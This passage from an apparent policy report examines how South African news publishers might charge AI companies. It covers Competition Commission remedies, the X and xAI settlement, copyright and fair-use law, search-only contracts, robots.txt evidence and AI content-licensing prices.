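The remedies require AI companies to give South African publishers the same controls as EU publishers. According to Markovitz, these include ways to keep articles out of model training, model updates and AI-written summaries. The companies must also train publishers to use the controls, and the Commission hopes this will help create a market for licensed content. Daily Maverick names Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that must provide this training.

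Four of the five agreed before the final report appeared. Several also promised other support:

| Company | Further AI support | Other support for publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI training for small independent and community media | The R688 million package and technical help |
| Microsoft | None listed | Contracts for five more national publishers on MSN, its news service |
| Meta | Quarterly workshops that include AI literacy | A media liaison office, advertising credits, and no minimum number of followers to earn money |
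| OpenAI | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI therefore gave the least, although its chatbot was one of the four products the Inquiry expected to affect news media most. The named companies do not include Anthropic, Perplexity or Amazon, which all run crawlers that visit news sites.

The promise to match the EU has limited value. Publishers anywhere can already disallow GPTBot or Google-Extended in robots.txt. The most important new control of 2026, which lets a site leave AI Overviews without leaving Google Search, began with an order from Britain's competition regulator. Because Britain is outside the EU, the South African remedy alone would not have required Google to extend that control. The remedy would matter more if the EU secured a control that Google or OpenAI wanted to keep within Europe.

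There is little sign so far that training has changed what publishers do. The share of news sites blocking at least one AI crawler barely rose between December 2025 and the 2026 count in *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*. Some publishers may have attended the training and decided not to block crawlers, and others may not have been trained yet.

### X, xAI and their appeals

Unlike the other large platforms, X stayed away from the public hearings and did not take part in the final negotiations, so the Commission imposed remedies without its agreement. Hodge told journalists on the day of publication that the Commission was comfortable that X would comply, though the company had 20 days to appeal.

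The imposed remedies included no cash payment. For three years, X had to offer all its revenue programmes in South Africa, run workshops for publishers and support digital literacy. xAI, Elon Musk's company that develops the chatbot Grok, had to teach publishers how to use its controls, including those over training on news content. Both companies appealed to the Competition Tribunal.

The Commission announced a settlement on 18 November 2026. Mawson (2026) reports in *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* that the settlement cut X's support from three years to two and turned xAI's duty into a voluntary undertaking. Both companies withdrew their appeals.

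#### What publishers will get

X must start its programme within six months of the amended remedies taking effect, so publishers that expected help in late 2025 may wait until well into 2027. X will hold workshops twice a year on earning money, reading audience data and planning posts. The workshops will also explain how publishers can control the use of their posts, including whether X uses them to train Grok.

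To join the revenue programmes, a publisher must attend at least one workshop, apply, and meet X's own rules. X will provide a paid-tier account where one is necessary, but the publisher must pay for it after two years. If there is enough demand, X will record the workshops and translate them into up to five local languages.

The settlement covers X's existing revenue tools and any it releases in South Africa on its normal schedule over the two years. X apparently does not have to release a new tool there sooner than planned.

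xAI will hold its own training twice a year for two years, covering Grok's settings and the use of robots.txt. This is close to what the Commission had originally ordered. The main loss is legal force, because a voluntary undertaking probably gives the Commission less power to act if xAI fails to deliver.

#### What X is worth to publishers

Access to X's revenue programmes has been worth very little. The Inquiry found that four South African news publishers had earned a combined $914.25 from Creator Revenue Sharing, which pays account holders a share of X's income. At the November 2025 exchange rate, that was about R15,800, or an average of less than R4,000 each. X replied that it did not track which accounts belonged to news media, and that the figures left out other publishers and journalists in its programmes. Including them would raise the total, but nothing suggests that a typical publisher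 earned much more.

X also sends publishers far fewer readers than it used to. By the Inquiry's count, X supplied 6.81% of the referrals that the country's news sites received in 2023, but only 0.51% a year later. Individual publishers reported smaller falls:

| Publisher | Fall in referrals from X | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Daily Maverick | 76% | 2022 to 2024 |
| Independent Media, one African-language title | 55% | March 2022 to 2024 |
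| Arena Holdings, one title | 47% | 2022 to 2024 |
| Maroela Media | 46% | 2022 to 2024 |
| Moneyweb | 43% | 2023 to 2024 |

Going from 6.81% to 0.51% in one year is a fall of more than 92%, larger than any loss in the table. The industry-wide figure and the publishers' figures probably use different sites or methods, so 92% is a poor estimate of what a typical publisher lost, but all the figures show a large fall.

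The Inquiry blamed the fall in referrals on X's demotion of posts with links. It also found that South African news media's posts containing links had declined by 35% to 45% between 2022 and 2024. Posting fewer links would itself have reduced referrals, although publishers may have posted fewer because the links no longer brought readers. Under the settlement, publishers get training in how to use X better, but X does not have to show their links to more people.

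#### Criticism and defence of the settlement

Arthur Goldstuck, who heads the research company World Wide Worx, told Mawson that X seemed to have been able to "run rings around" the Commission. He thought the terms were no win for South African media and that X had persuaded the Commission to approve training that would make journalists more active users of X.

An annexure to the Inquiry's final report supports part of this criticism. It records that X had offered to train publishers to use its service and explore ways of earning money there. After a year of appeals, X has agreed to something close to that offer.

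The Commission's spokesperson, Siyabulela Makunga, said the commitments would help publishers earn money on X and make informed choices about how their work is used. Hodge said the commitments were significant because they moved from remedies to implementation. The Herald's *Competition Commission defends X media deal* (2026) reports that the Commission considers the agreement a realistic basis for future collective bargaining, and that critics say the agreement guarantees publishers no income.

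The prospect of a compulsory payment disappeared when the Commission dropped the levy, a year before the settlement, although TechCentral's *X and xAI escape a payout in South Africa's media inquiry* (2026) could give the impression that the settlement cancelled a payment. The settlement removed one year of support from X and made xAI's duty non-binding. The Commission avoided a Tribunal case that it might have lost and that would have delayed the training further. But X and xAI obtained easier terms by refusing to agree and then appealing, and other companies may remember that the next time the Commission asks them to negotiate.

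## Whether the law lets publishers charge

The Inquiry did not result in an AI licensing fee, so a publisher needs a right under copyright law or a contract to charge one. No South African judgment on AI training was known by early December 2026, so publishers and AI companies must argue from rules that Parliament wrote for newspapers and broadcasters.

### What copyright protects in a news report

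The *Copyright Act, 1978* protects an original article once someone has written it down, but not the facts in it. Section 12(8) also excludes "news of the day that are mere items of press information".

The High Court in Johannesburg applied these rules in 2016, after the financial news site Moneyweb sued Media24 over seven articles. Karjiker (2016), in *News Reports And Fair Dealing*, describes the ruling as the first to consider fair dealing, a set of uses that the Act allows without the owner's consent. Moneyweb won on only one article:

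| Articles | Result | Reason |
|---:|---|---|
| 4 | Lost | Too little evidence of what the journalists had contributed |
| 2 | Lost | Media24 had not copied a substantial part |
| 1 | Won | Media24 had copied the article word for word |

Karjiker was surprised that four long articles failed the test of originality, and suspects that Moneyweb expected the judge to accept without proof that work had gone into reporting them. A publisher suing an AI company over thousands of articles could have to prove the work behind each one. It should keep notes, drafts and editing records, at least for its most valuable reporting.

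The court took "press information" to mean whatever people tell the press knowing it will become public, including answers in interviews. *Exclusive Rights in News and the Application of Fair Dealing* interprets the phrase more narrowly, to cover statements issued to the media but not journalists' reports. Under either interpretation, a lightly edited press release has little protection.

An investigation gets more copyright protection, but only for its wording. The court in Moneyweb's case confirmed that nobody owns the concept of a news story, TechCentral reported. If a newspaper spends six months proving that a councillor took bribes, an AI service can repeat the finding in its own words without infringing copyright. Moneyweb also sued for unlawful competition, but the court was reluctant to use that claim to forbid copying that copyright law allows.

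### Who owns the right to license

A publisher may not own all the rights it wants to sell. Under section 21 of the Act, a newspaper's owner holds the copyright in an employee's article only for publication in a newspaper, magazine or similar periodical. The journalist owns the rest, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

A staff journalist may well own the right that an AI company would need, because training a model is not publication in a newspaper. A publisher should check its employment contracts before it offers a licence. It also needs a signed document from any freelance writer whose copyright it wants to take over.

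### Copying, training, storage and summaries

The Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce an article "in any manner or form". An AI company may do this at several points, and the publisher's claim differs at each:

| What the company does | Publisher's claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a page during a crawl | The company reproduced the whole article | The copy was probably made abroad |
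| Trains a model on it | Training required more copies, and the model may contain one | Place, and whether a model's numbers can be a copy |
| Stores it for retrieval | The index holds a lasting copy of the text | Place, and the publisher cannot inspect the index |
| Shows a summary | The answer reproduces a substantial part in South Africa | Facts are free, and a paraphrase may take too little of the wording |

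An AI company cannot avoid the first three claims just by buying the text from another scraper, because a copy made from a copy is also a reproduction under the Act.

Whether a summary infringes copyright depends largely on how closely it follows the article. In the Moneyweb case, the court found that five paragraphs from a much longer article were not a substantial part of it, even though they included some of the introduction. Many AI answers take less than that. But the Act treats translation as an adaptation, which only the owner may authorise, so a chatbot that translates most of an English report into isiZulu is easier to challenge than one that summarises it in two English sentences.

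### How far fair dealing reaches

Section 12 of the *Copyright Act, 1978* limits fair dealing to listed purposes, including research, private study and personal use by "the person using the work"; criticism and review; and the reporting of current events in the press, broadcasts or films.

Commercial training does not fit well into this list of permitted uses. A company could call training a form of research, but it copies the articles to build a product for sale. It has a better argument when a user asks a chatbot to read an article. The company can then say that the user is making personal use of the article and that the chatbot is only her tool. The publisher would answer that the company made the copy and charges for the service. No South African court appears to have decided between these positions.

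A chatbot that summarises the news is reporting current events in an ordinary sense, but it is not obviously a newspaper, a "similar periodical" or a broadcaster. Its use would also have to be fair. Media24's use was unfair because it copied the whole article within seven hours and its version was likely to replace Moneyweb's. An AI answer may appear just as quickly and also replace a visit to the publisher's site, but usually copies far less of the text. A link to the article would satisfy the duty to name the source.

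Two other exceptions may help AI companies. Anyone may quote a published article if the quotation is fair, is no longer than its purpose justifies, and names the source. The press may also reproduce articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the owner has "expressly reserved" that right. An AI company would struggle to show that it belongs to the press, and a publisher can rule out this exception by printing a reservation on each article.

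### The problem of place

Copyright under the Act covers only acts done in South Africa. If an AI company's crawler copies a Johannesburg newspaper onto a computer in Virginia and the company trains its model there, the company can argue that it did nothing the Act forbids.

The Supreme Court of Appeal's decision in *Gallo Africa v Sting Music* (2010) prevents a publisher from simply bringing the American claim in a South African court. The owners of the musical Umoja had sued in Johannesburg over alleged infringements in South Africa and 19 other countries. The court likened copyright to land, where only the courts of the country in which the land lies can hear disputes over it. It refused to hear the foreign claims, even though the defendants were South African and the work was created in South Africa.

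A publisher could sue in the United States instead. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, American law must protect a South African article as it protects an American one. But the publisher would have to pay American lawyers and overcome defences available under American law. To claim statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss, it would generally need to have registered the article with the US Copyright Office before the infringement. Few South African publishers are likely to have registered their daily news.

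Publishers' best local claim concerns AI answers shown to people in South Africa. The Act forbids "causing" another person to copy a work in the country, and a company that sends most of a news story to a phone there arguably does that. A publisher could also argue that an AI company imports or distributes an infringing article when it offers a foreign-trained model locally. That argument works only if a court treats the model as an "article" and the company knew that making it infringed copyright, or would have if it had been made in South Africa.

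Even then, the publisher has to bring the company before a local court. The company generally has to be present or resident in the court's area, or the publisher has to attach some of the company's property.

### The Copyright Amendment Bill

The Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with fair use, a more open exception. Section 12A would permit fair uses for purposes "such as" research, education, parody and news reporting, so unlisted purposes could also qualify. To decide whether a use is fair, a court would consider the nature of the work, how much the user took, the purpose of the use, and whether the use substitutes for the work in its market.

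This would give an AI company a defence for training its models, which fair dealing barely does. The company could argue that a model serves a different purpose from a news report and that nobody reads the training copies. A publisher would point to the market test, especially if the model's answers keep readers away from the publisher's site.

Parliament passed the Bill in 2024, but President Cyril Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court instead of signing it. According to the Constitutional Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the court upheld the fair use clause on 26 June. It struck down only section 12D(1) to (5), which would have allowed educational institutions to copy textbooks and other works too freely. The court ruled only on the President's objections, so copyright owners can challenge the fair use clause again once it becomes law.

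Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* argues that the judgment rules out a fair use defence for mass commercial training whose outputs compete with the originals. The law firm bases this on the court's narrow reading of "such as" and its treatment of the market test as mandatory. But the firm represented a participant in the case, and it acknowledges that the judgment does not consider generative AI. Its prediction is plausible, but even if it is right, a company could still argue that its own outputs do not compete with the news.

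AI companies can cite other parts of the judgment. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* reports that the court valued fair use for its flexibility and for protecting uses that create something new. The court also warned that overly strict copyright can stifle innovation. The market test would probably decide many disputes, so evidence of lost readers becomes more useful to a publisher.

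In July, Acts Online's *Constitutional Court Rules on Copyright and Performers’ Protection Amendment Bills* (2026) reported that Parliament would reconsider only the rejected provisions and limit public comment to them. Adams & Adams wants Parliament to address generative AI at the same time, because neither the Act nor the Bill has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. No replacement text had appeared by early December. The present Act applies until the Bill becomes law, as the music rights organisation SAMRO (2026) told its members.

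#### The withdrawn AI policy

South Africa's draft AI policy would not have settled whether publishers can charge AI companies. Kangxin's *South Africa's Draft National AI Policy*, a republished legal commentary, says the draft recognised a tension between AI development and creators' rights, including over training data. The commentary mentions no payment rule, and the policy could not have created one without legislation.

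The government published the draft AI policy on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later, communications minister Solly Malatsi announced its withdrawal because its reference list contained invented sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb (2026) credits News24, one of the sites that could benefit from a licensing rule, with finding them.

The new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will open only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, the officials responsible told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to discuss the draft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Committee members were considering a separate AI Act, which could cover training data if Parliament chose to include it.

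### What foreign courts have decided

AI companies usually train their models abroad, so foreign rulings may affect South African publishers more than South Africa's own Act does. Those rulings do not bind South African judges, and several concern books, songs or pictures rather than news.

In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, an American judge ruled in February 2025 that Ross had no fair use defence for copying editorial summaries from a legal database to build a competing search tool. Ross's product did not generate text, so the ruling did not settle how fair use applies to chatbots.

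In June 2025, a US court ruled in *Bartz v Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per eligible book. The settlement covered books registered in the United States and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It did not set a price for news that crawlers collect from public websites.

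Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district decided *Kadrey v Meta* for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market. The judge added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A publisher with good evidence of lost sales could therefore win.

A copyright claim over AI training can depend on where the training happened. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its training claim because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, so the High Court in London did not decide whether training in Britain would infringe. In November 2025, the court held that an image model that did not store Getty's pictures was not an infringing copy. A South African publisher that called a foreign-trained model an infringing import would have to explain why its case differs.

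A week later, a Munich court took a different view of stored text in *GEMA v OpenAI*. It found that song lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce were present in the model as copies, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The case concerned nine well-known songs, and the court did not decide how the law treats an article that a model was trained on but cannot reproduce.

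The closest American case on AI summaries of news is *Advance Local Media v Cohere*. In November 2025, a New York judge allowed a group of publishers to proceed with a claim that Cohere's summaries followed their articles closely enough to replace them. The judge did not decide whether the summaries infringed copyright.

### The AI companies' case

The AI companies' main defence is that a model learns from articles without republishing them. A single news report, such as one about a burst pipe, has almost no effect on a model trained on an enormous body of text. Copyright gives writers control over their expression so that everyone else can freely use the facts. If a company had to pay for learning that a pipe had burst, publishers would gain a right that no legislature has given them, to control information. According to *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026), technology companies are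 already spending millions in court to establish that nobody owns facts.

The companies can add that publishers put their articles on the open web and invited search engines to copy them. Under the Act, a licence can arise from conduct alone. Most South African news sites did not name any AI crawler in robots.txt, although OpenAI and Google had published ways to opt out. A company could reasonably say that it took this conduct as permission. If a court rejected all these arguments, the company could still argue that it made the copies outside South Africa.

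Publishers have good answers to part of this case. The Act forbids copying "in any manner or form", so it does not matter that nobody reads the training copies. Letting a search engine index a page in return for readers does not obviously permit a company to build a product that may replace the page. Even so, under present South African law, a claim over training done abroad will probably fail because of where the copying happened. A claim over long verbatim passages shown to South African users has a fair chance of succeeding.

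### Website terms that allow only search

Some British publishers have tried to avoid these questions by relying on contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 websites had added "search-only contracts" to their terms. The contracts prohibit AI companies from copying and reusing articles and set a charge, typically £500 per article. They come from the Movement for an Open Web (MOW), a campaign group.

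Under MOW's plan, the publisher questions a chatbot until its answers show that it has used an article, then invoices the company that owns it. If the company does not pay, the publisher can file a claim online for about £50 and argue it in a county court without a lawyer. If the court orders payment and the company still refuses, bailiffs can seize property from its British offices.

Trusted Reviews adopted the terms and began recording which bots ignored them, and it seemed that all the bots did. Ponsford points out that Chris Dicker, chief executive of the site's publisher, could send thousands of invoices. Dicker believes that AI companies would find it harder to dispute a claim under contract law than under copyright law. A contract can also restrict the use of facts, which copyright does not protect.

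#### Whether a crawler can accept a contract

Under South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, a program can form a contract for the company that uses it even if no one there reads the terms, provided that someone could have reviewed them beforehand. A published page of terms may meet that condition.

Publishers would find it harder to show that fetching a page amounts to acceptance. Their servers send articles to anyone who requests them, and the terms are often on a separate page that a crawler doesn't need to open. An AI company would argue that it never agreed to pay £500, and that a publisher cannot create a debt by announcing a fee on its website. Publishers objected on similar grounds when Meta tried to treat continued use of a business account as consent to crawling.

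A publisher can strengthen its position by making an AI company take a deliberate step to accept its terms. It could email the terms to the company's legal department and block the crawler until the company requests access. If the company then obtains and uses a login or payment key, a court could much more easily find an agreement. Sending the terms alone would help less, because silence is not normally acceptance. If the company kept crawling after receiving them, however, that would be some evidence of acceptance.

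The contract binds only the company that accepted it. Dicker named about ten outside scrapers, including Bright Data, that collect material from his site, apparently for resale to AI companies. If a chatbot's owner bought an article from one of them, the publisher may have a contract claim against the scraper but not the owner. Questioning the chatbot also cannot show where it got an article that appears on several websites.

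The British plan would need changes in South Africa. Small claims courts there accept claims only from individuals, so a publishing company would have to use a more expensive court. A court can also reduce a penalty for breach of contract if the penalty is out of proportion to the harm. An AI company could therefore argue against a £500 charge for an article that earns a few rand from advertising.

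The Copyright Amendment Bill could make contracts even less useful to publishers. It would make a contract term unenforceable if the term forbids something that copyright law permits. If a court found that training was fair use, publishers might be unable to use a search-only contract to prohibit it.

### What robots.txt and a log add in court

A dated refusal in robots.txt is probably more useful in a copyright case than in a contract case, because it records what the publisher did not permit. Under section 22 of the Act, the owner can at any time withdraw a licence inferred from conduct, so a company that might have claimed permission before the refusal would struggle to do so afterwards.

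A copyright owner can withdraw a licence granted by contract only as the contract allows. For example, a publisher that accepted Meta's advertising terms may be unable to cancel Meta's permission to crawl by editing robots.txt.

The server log can show that the company received the publisher's refusal. Suppose a verified training crawler fetches robots.txt at 03:10, and the file disallows the whole site. At 03:14, the crawler fetches an investigative article, and the server sends 48,000 bytes. The two log entries, together with a saved copy of that day's robots.txt, are good evidence that the company downloaded the article four minutes after receiving the refusal.

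This could affect how much a company owes as well as whether it is liable. Section 24 protects a defendant from damages if it had no reason to suspect that a work was under copyright, which a large AI company could hardly claim about a newspaper. If other relief would be inadequate, the court can award additional damages after considering how flagrant the infringement was and how the defendant benefited. Ignoring a refusal would help to show that the infringement was flagrant. Since 1997, copyright owners have also been able to claim a reasonable royalty instead of damages, and a log of verified fetches would help to calculate it.

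If every address in the same log belongs to an American data centre, the AI company can use the log to argue that the copying happened outside South Africa. The log also cannot prove that the company used the article. For that, the publisher would need saved AI answers that closely follow the article's wording, or internal records that a court orders the company to hand over.

Robots.txt also has limited force as a barrier. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI, by ignoring the file, had broken American law against bypassing access controls. The judge compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A login or a server block is a real barrier, so a publisher that plans to sue has another reason to use one.

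#### Crawlers that hide their identity

This evidence is little help against a crawler that pretends to be a reader, because the publisher does not know whom to sue. In 2026, New York lawmakers passed a bill to address this, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. It would let a news organisation ask for a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify the operator of a hidden crawler, and then seek damages and a court order to stop the crawling (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*). The bill was waiting for the governor's signature in late June. It applies to "covered" news sites, so a South African publisher would first have to show that its site qualifies.

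A British bill would also ban bots from hiding who runs them or why they are visiting. Publishers support it, but Tobitt thinks it is unlikely to pass without the government's backing.

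## Setting a price for access

A publisher with a right to charge still has to set a price, and few public prices exist as a guide. The fee could be a flat annual sum, a charge each time the AI company fetches a page, a charge each time an answer uses an article, a share of the company's revenue, or compensation for lost visits.

| Basis | What must be measured | Who holds the data | How a publisher could game it | How an AI company could game it |
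|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat annual sum | Nothing after signing, but both sides need an estimate of value first | Mostly the AI company | Cut original reporting once the money is guaranteed | Collect the archive in the first year, then not renew |
| Price per fetch | Verified article fetches | Both | Split stories over several pages, or make trivial edits that attract new visits | Keep copies, or buy the text from another scraper |
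| Price per use | Answers that draw on an article | The AI company | Send the service automated questions that its own articles answer | Define "use" narrowly |
| Share of revenue | The service's revenue, and each publisher's part in earning it | The AI company | Send the same automated questions | Book the income under another product |
| Lost visits | Visits that never happened | Nobody, though each side holds some evidence | Blame AI for every missing reader | Say the reader would not have come anyway |

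A flat sum is predictable and cheap to administer, but it leaves a publisher with less to bargain with at renewal, because the publisher cannot remove its archive from a model that has already been trained on it.

A price per fetch is the only one of these fees that a publisher can check by itself. Each charge matches a request in the publisher's own log, according to a guide from Prebid, an organisation behind widely used advertising software (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*).

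If the AI company pays per use, the publisher depends on the company's own count, so the contract should require monthly usage reports for each article and let an independent auditor check them.

Under a revenue share, suppose an AI company earns R10 million a month from a service in South Africa and sets aside 20% for publishers. A site that supplied 1% of the material would get R20,000 a month. If the company sells the service as part of a larger package, it and the publishers first have to agree how much of the package price counts as revenue from the service.

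The consultancy Mather Economics used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). No AI company is known to have agreed to such a share.

Some publishers' advisers want the payment to reflect the value of the question as well. Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?* quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works for publishers, who calls this the most complicated method "but by far the best". It could work badly for news publishers, because an answer about car insurance may earn an AI company far more than one about a council meeting. Google says advertisements beside South African news searches earn it very little.

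Compensation for lost visits is easy to explain to a regulator, but it leaves out other value that AI companies get from news. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that news also gives models language, facts and current information, and that search engines and social networks underpaid publishers because publishers accepted referrals as the measure of value. If fees covered only lost visits, a company that trained on a newspaper's articles but never used them to answer questions might owe nothing.

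### Why a fetch is a poor unit of value

At R20 per 1,000 fetches, ChatGPT's 424 visits to Newswire's tsunami page would have earned R8.48, though many of those visits probably returned text that ChatGPT had already fetched. A training crawler's single fetch of a corruption investigation that took six months would have earned two cents, and the AI company could train every later model on that copy without visiting the site again.

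Cloudflare, which sells a system for charging per fetch, now accepts this criticism. In the company's July 2026 announcement, *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value". An AI service may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single fetch, while another page is crawled constantly and never appears in an answer. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed.

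Cloudflare is testing a signal that would let crawlers skip pages that haven't changed. This would lower publishers' server costs, but it would also lower the income of any publisher paid per fetch, even if AI companies used its articles as much as before.

A single training fetch is not always valuable, because most individual articles have almost no effect on a large model. The collection as a whole is more valuable, especially if no other source has the same material. A publisher should therefore price training by the archive and the length of the licence rather than by the number of fetches.

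Charging per use has a different problem, because most fetched pages may never be used in an answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, cites AirOps research on more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers. If the invented site's 200,000 user-triggered fetches followed that pattern, 30,000 would count as uses. The publisher would then have to charge about R133 per 1,000 uses to earn as much as it would at R20 per 1,000 fetches.

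Pachal objects to treating the other 85% as worthless, because a page can shape an answer that does not cite it, and a page that is useless for one question may be needed for the next. He also distinguishes between buyers. A company that answers questions wants to pay only for what it uses, but a company that builds an index benefits from having as many pages as possible. It makes sense to charge the answering company per use and the index builder for access.

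Whether a publisher is paid can depend on how "use" is defined. Google's AI contribution pilot pays websites whose pages contribute significantly while the model is writing an answer. According to *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026), a page that only confirms a fact does not qualify, and neither does a link that Google adds afterwards, so a newspaper could appear as a source under an AI Overview and receive nothing.

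### What crawl charges and marketplaces pay

#### Cloudflare

Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server can respond with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. A crawler that accepts the price repeats the request with a message agreeing to pay, and Cloudflare sends the page, bills the AI company and pays the publisher. For each crawler, the publisher can charge, allow free access or refuse access, as PPC Land explains.

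The minimum price is $0.001 per page fetched, or $1 per 1,000. In November 2026 the system was still open only to selected customers. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays through it or disclosed its share of the money, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the system brings publishers a useful income.

Cloudflare is now turning the system into Pay Per Use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, plans to pay when a publisher's content appears in its results. Another, You.com, lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Neither has disclosed a price.

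#### TollBit

TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, said that nearly 20% of the almost 7,000 sites in the company's network had made money from its paywall for bots, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Those sites earned between hundreds of dollars and tens of thousands a month, while the rest had earned nothing from the paywall. Without a median, the range doesn't show how much a typical paid site receives.

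TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports that the company detected more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026 and directed about 2.6 billion of them, roughly 12%, to its paywall. Directing a scrape to the paywall does not necessarily result in payment. Tobitt's *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (2026) reports that TollBit co-founder Olivia Joslin expects bots to become publishers' main source of revenue, but said in April that the money was "not going to make their year".

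#### Google

The best evidence on what small sites earn comes from Google's pilot. Rijo relays figures from the technology publication The Information:

| Participant | Payments from Google |
|---|---|
| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One that joined later | About $50,000 to $60,000 in total |
| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 each over several months |

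About 100 sites receive money, but for several small and midsize ones it comes to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Sites on niche subjects with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more.

Google shows each participant in its AI licensing program a monthly figure but does not explain the calculation. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that critics consider the program a "legal fig leaf". Google calls it an early pilot for learning how to reward high-quality content, in addition to the traffic it already sends. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports that Google has acknowledged paying some news publications for content it uses to develop AI features.

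#### The RSL collective and Microsoft

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) began as a standard way for websites to publish their licensing terms. In November 2026 the collective behind it became the Internet Licensing Collective and announced Yahoo as its first paying customer. Yahoo pays one fee for its AI search engine, Scout, to access all the members' content. The fee rises with revenue, but the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, declined to tell Guaglione the amount.

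Publishers of any size can join, so the scheme is more accessible to a small South African site than a direct deal. According to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, the collective divides the fee partly by how an answer uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. A publisher may earn less when its content is used to check a fact than when it is used in other ways, but it would earn nothing for that use under Google's rules.

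Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace with eight invited publishers, according to Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). No figures for their earnings had become public by early December.

#### Why so few buyers pay

All these systems compete with free or cheap scraping. In Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*, the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell says "the black market is the marketplace". Data brokers crawl the web and sell what they collect, often to AI developers. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. Cloudflare's minimum is the same, but Exa doesn't necessarily pass any of the money on to the publisher.

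Some brokers may start sharing their income. In May, Fortune (2026) reported on Index, a scheme in which the broker Parallel pays publishers when AI agents use their work.

### Publishers' deals with AI companies

Direct deals pay far more than any of these systems. Most are confidential, and the best-known sums come from press reports rather than from the parties.

| Publisher | AI company | Sum | Status |
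|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $250 million over five years | Reported |
| The New York Times | Amazon | About $20 million a year | Reported |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Stated by Digital Content Next |
| Thomson Reuters | Not specified | $33 million in AI licensing revenue | Company's own figure |

Even the News Corp figure is uncertain. Rijo gives it as more than $250 million, while the Australian publisher Scott Purcell describes it as "up to" $250 million, with part of it paid in credits for OpenAI's technology. Credits are worth their face value only to a publisher that would have bought the technology anyway.

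The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training rights are becoming less common in AI licensing deals. This is a problem for South African publishers, whose best argument for payment concerns training. Brookings considers it a mistake to price only the material used in answers, because the models that generate those answers were trained on publishers' work.

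No African publisher appears in the table. An African publisher may have signed a confidential deal, but the Inquiry found that AI companies had little interest in local deals. Brookings describes local and non-English publishers as effectively absent from the market. Microsoft has promised South African publishers contracts for MSN, but nothing published indicates that the contracts cover AI.

#### The argument that licensing income will be small

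Purcell co-founded the independent Australian publication Man of Many. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (August 2026), he argued that publishers were mistaking a few exceptional deals for the market rate. By one count, he said, the main AI companies had committed about $3 billion to some 50 publisher deals since 2023, nearly all with global brands. He thought a midsize independent publisher could expect "low hundreds of thousands a year at best".

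Purcell cites the prices of Bright Data, a scraping company that sells news articles at $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a US cent each. At that rate, Man of Many's archive of more than 10,000 articles, which cost millions to produce, would sell for about $25. Purcell concludes that AI companies base the price of journalism on the cheapest substitute rather than on its production cost or its usefulness to a model.

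A licence could be worth more than the $25 figure suggests. Bright Data can sell the same copy to any number of customers, and its price covers delivery of the text, not permission from the copyright owner. Purcell notes that Meta and X both lost lawsuits against Bright Data in 2024, but those cases concerned public data on social networks. A publisher that owns its articles can bring a copyright claim, and the threat of one can greatly raise the price. Anthropic could get pirated books for free but ended up paying about $3,000 for each eligible title.

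His wider argument has stronger support. Receipts from Google and TollBit show that most small sites earn little or nothing. Pachal reports that large deals appear to be slowing, and one publishing executive said that talks with AI companies had almost stopped.

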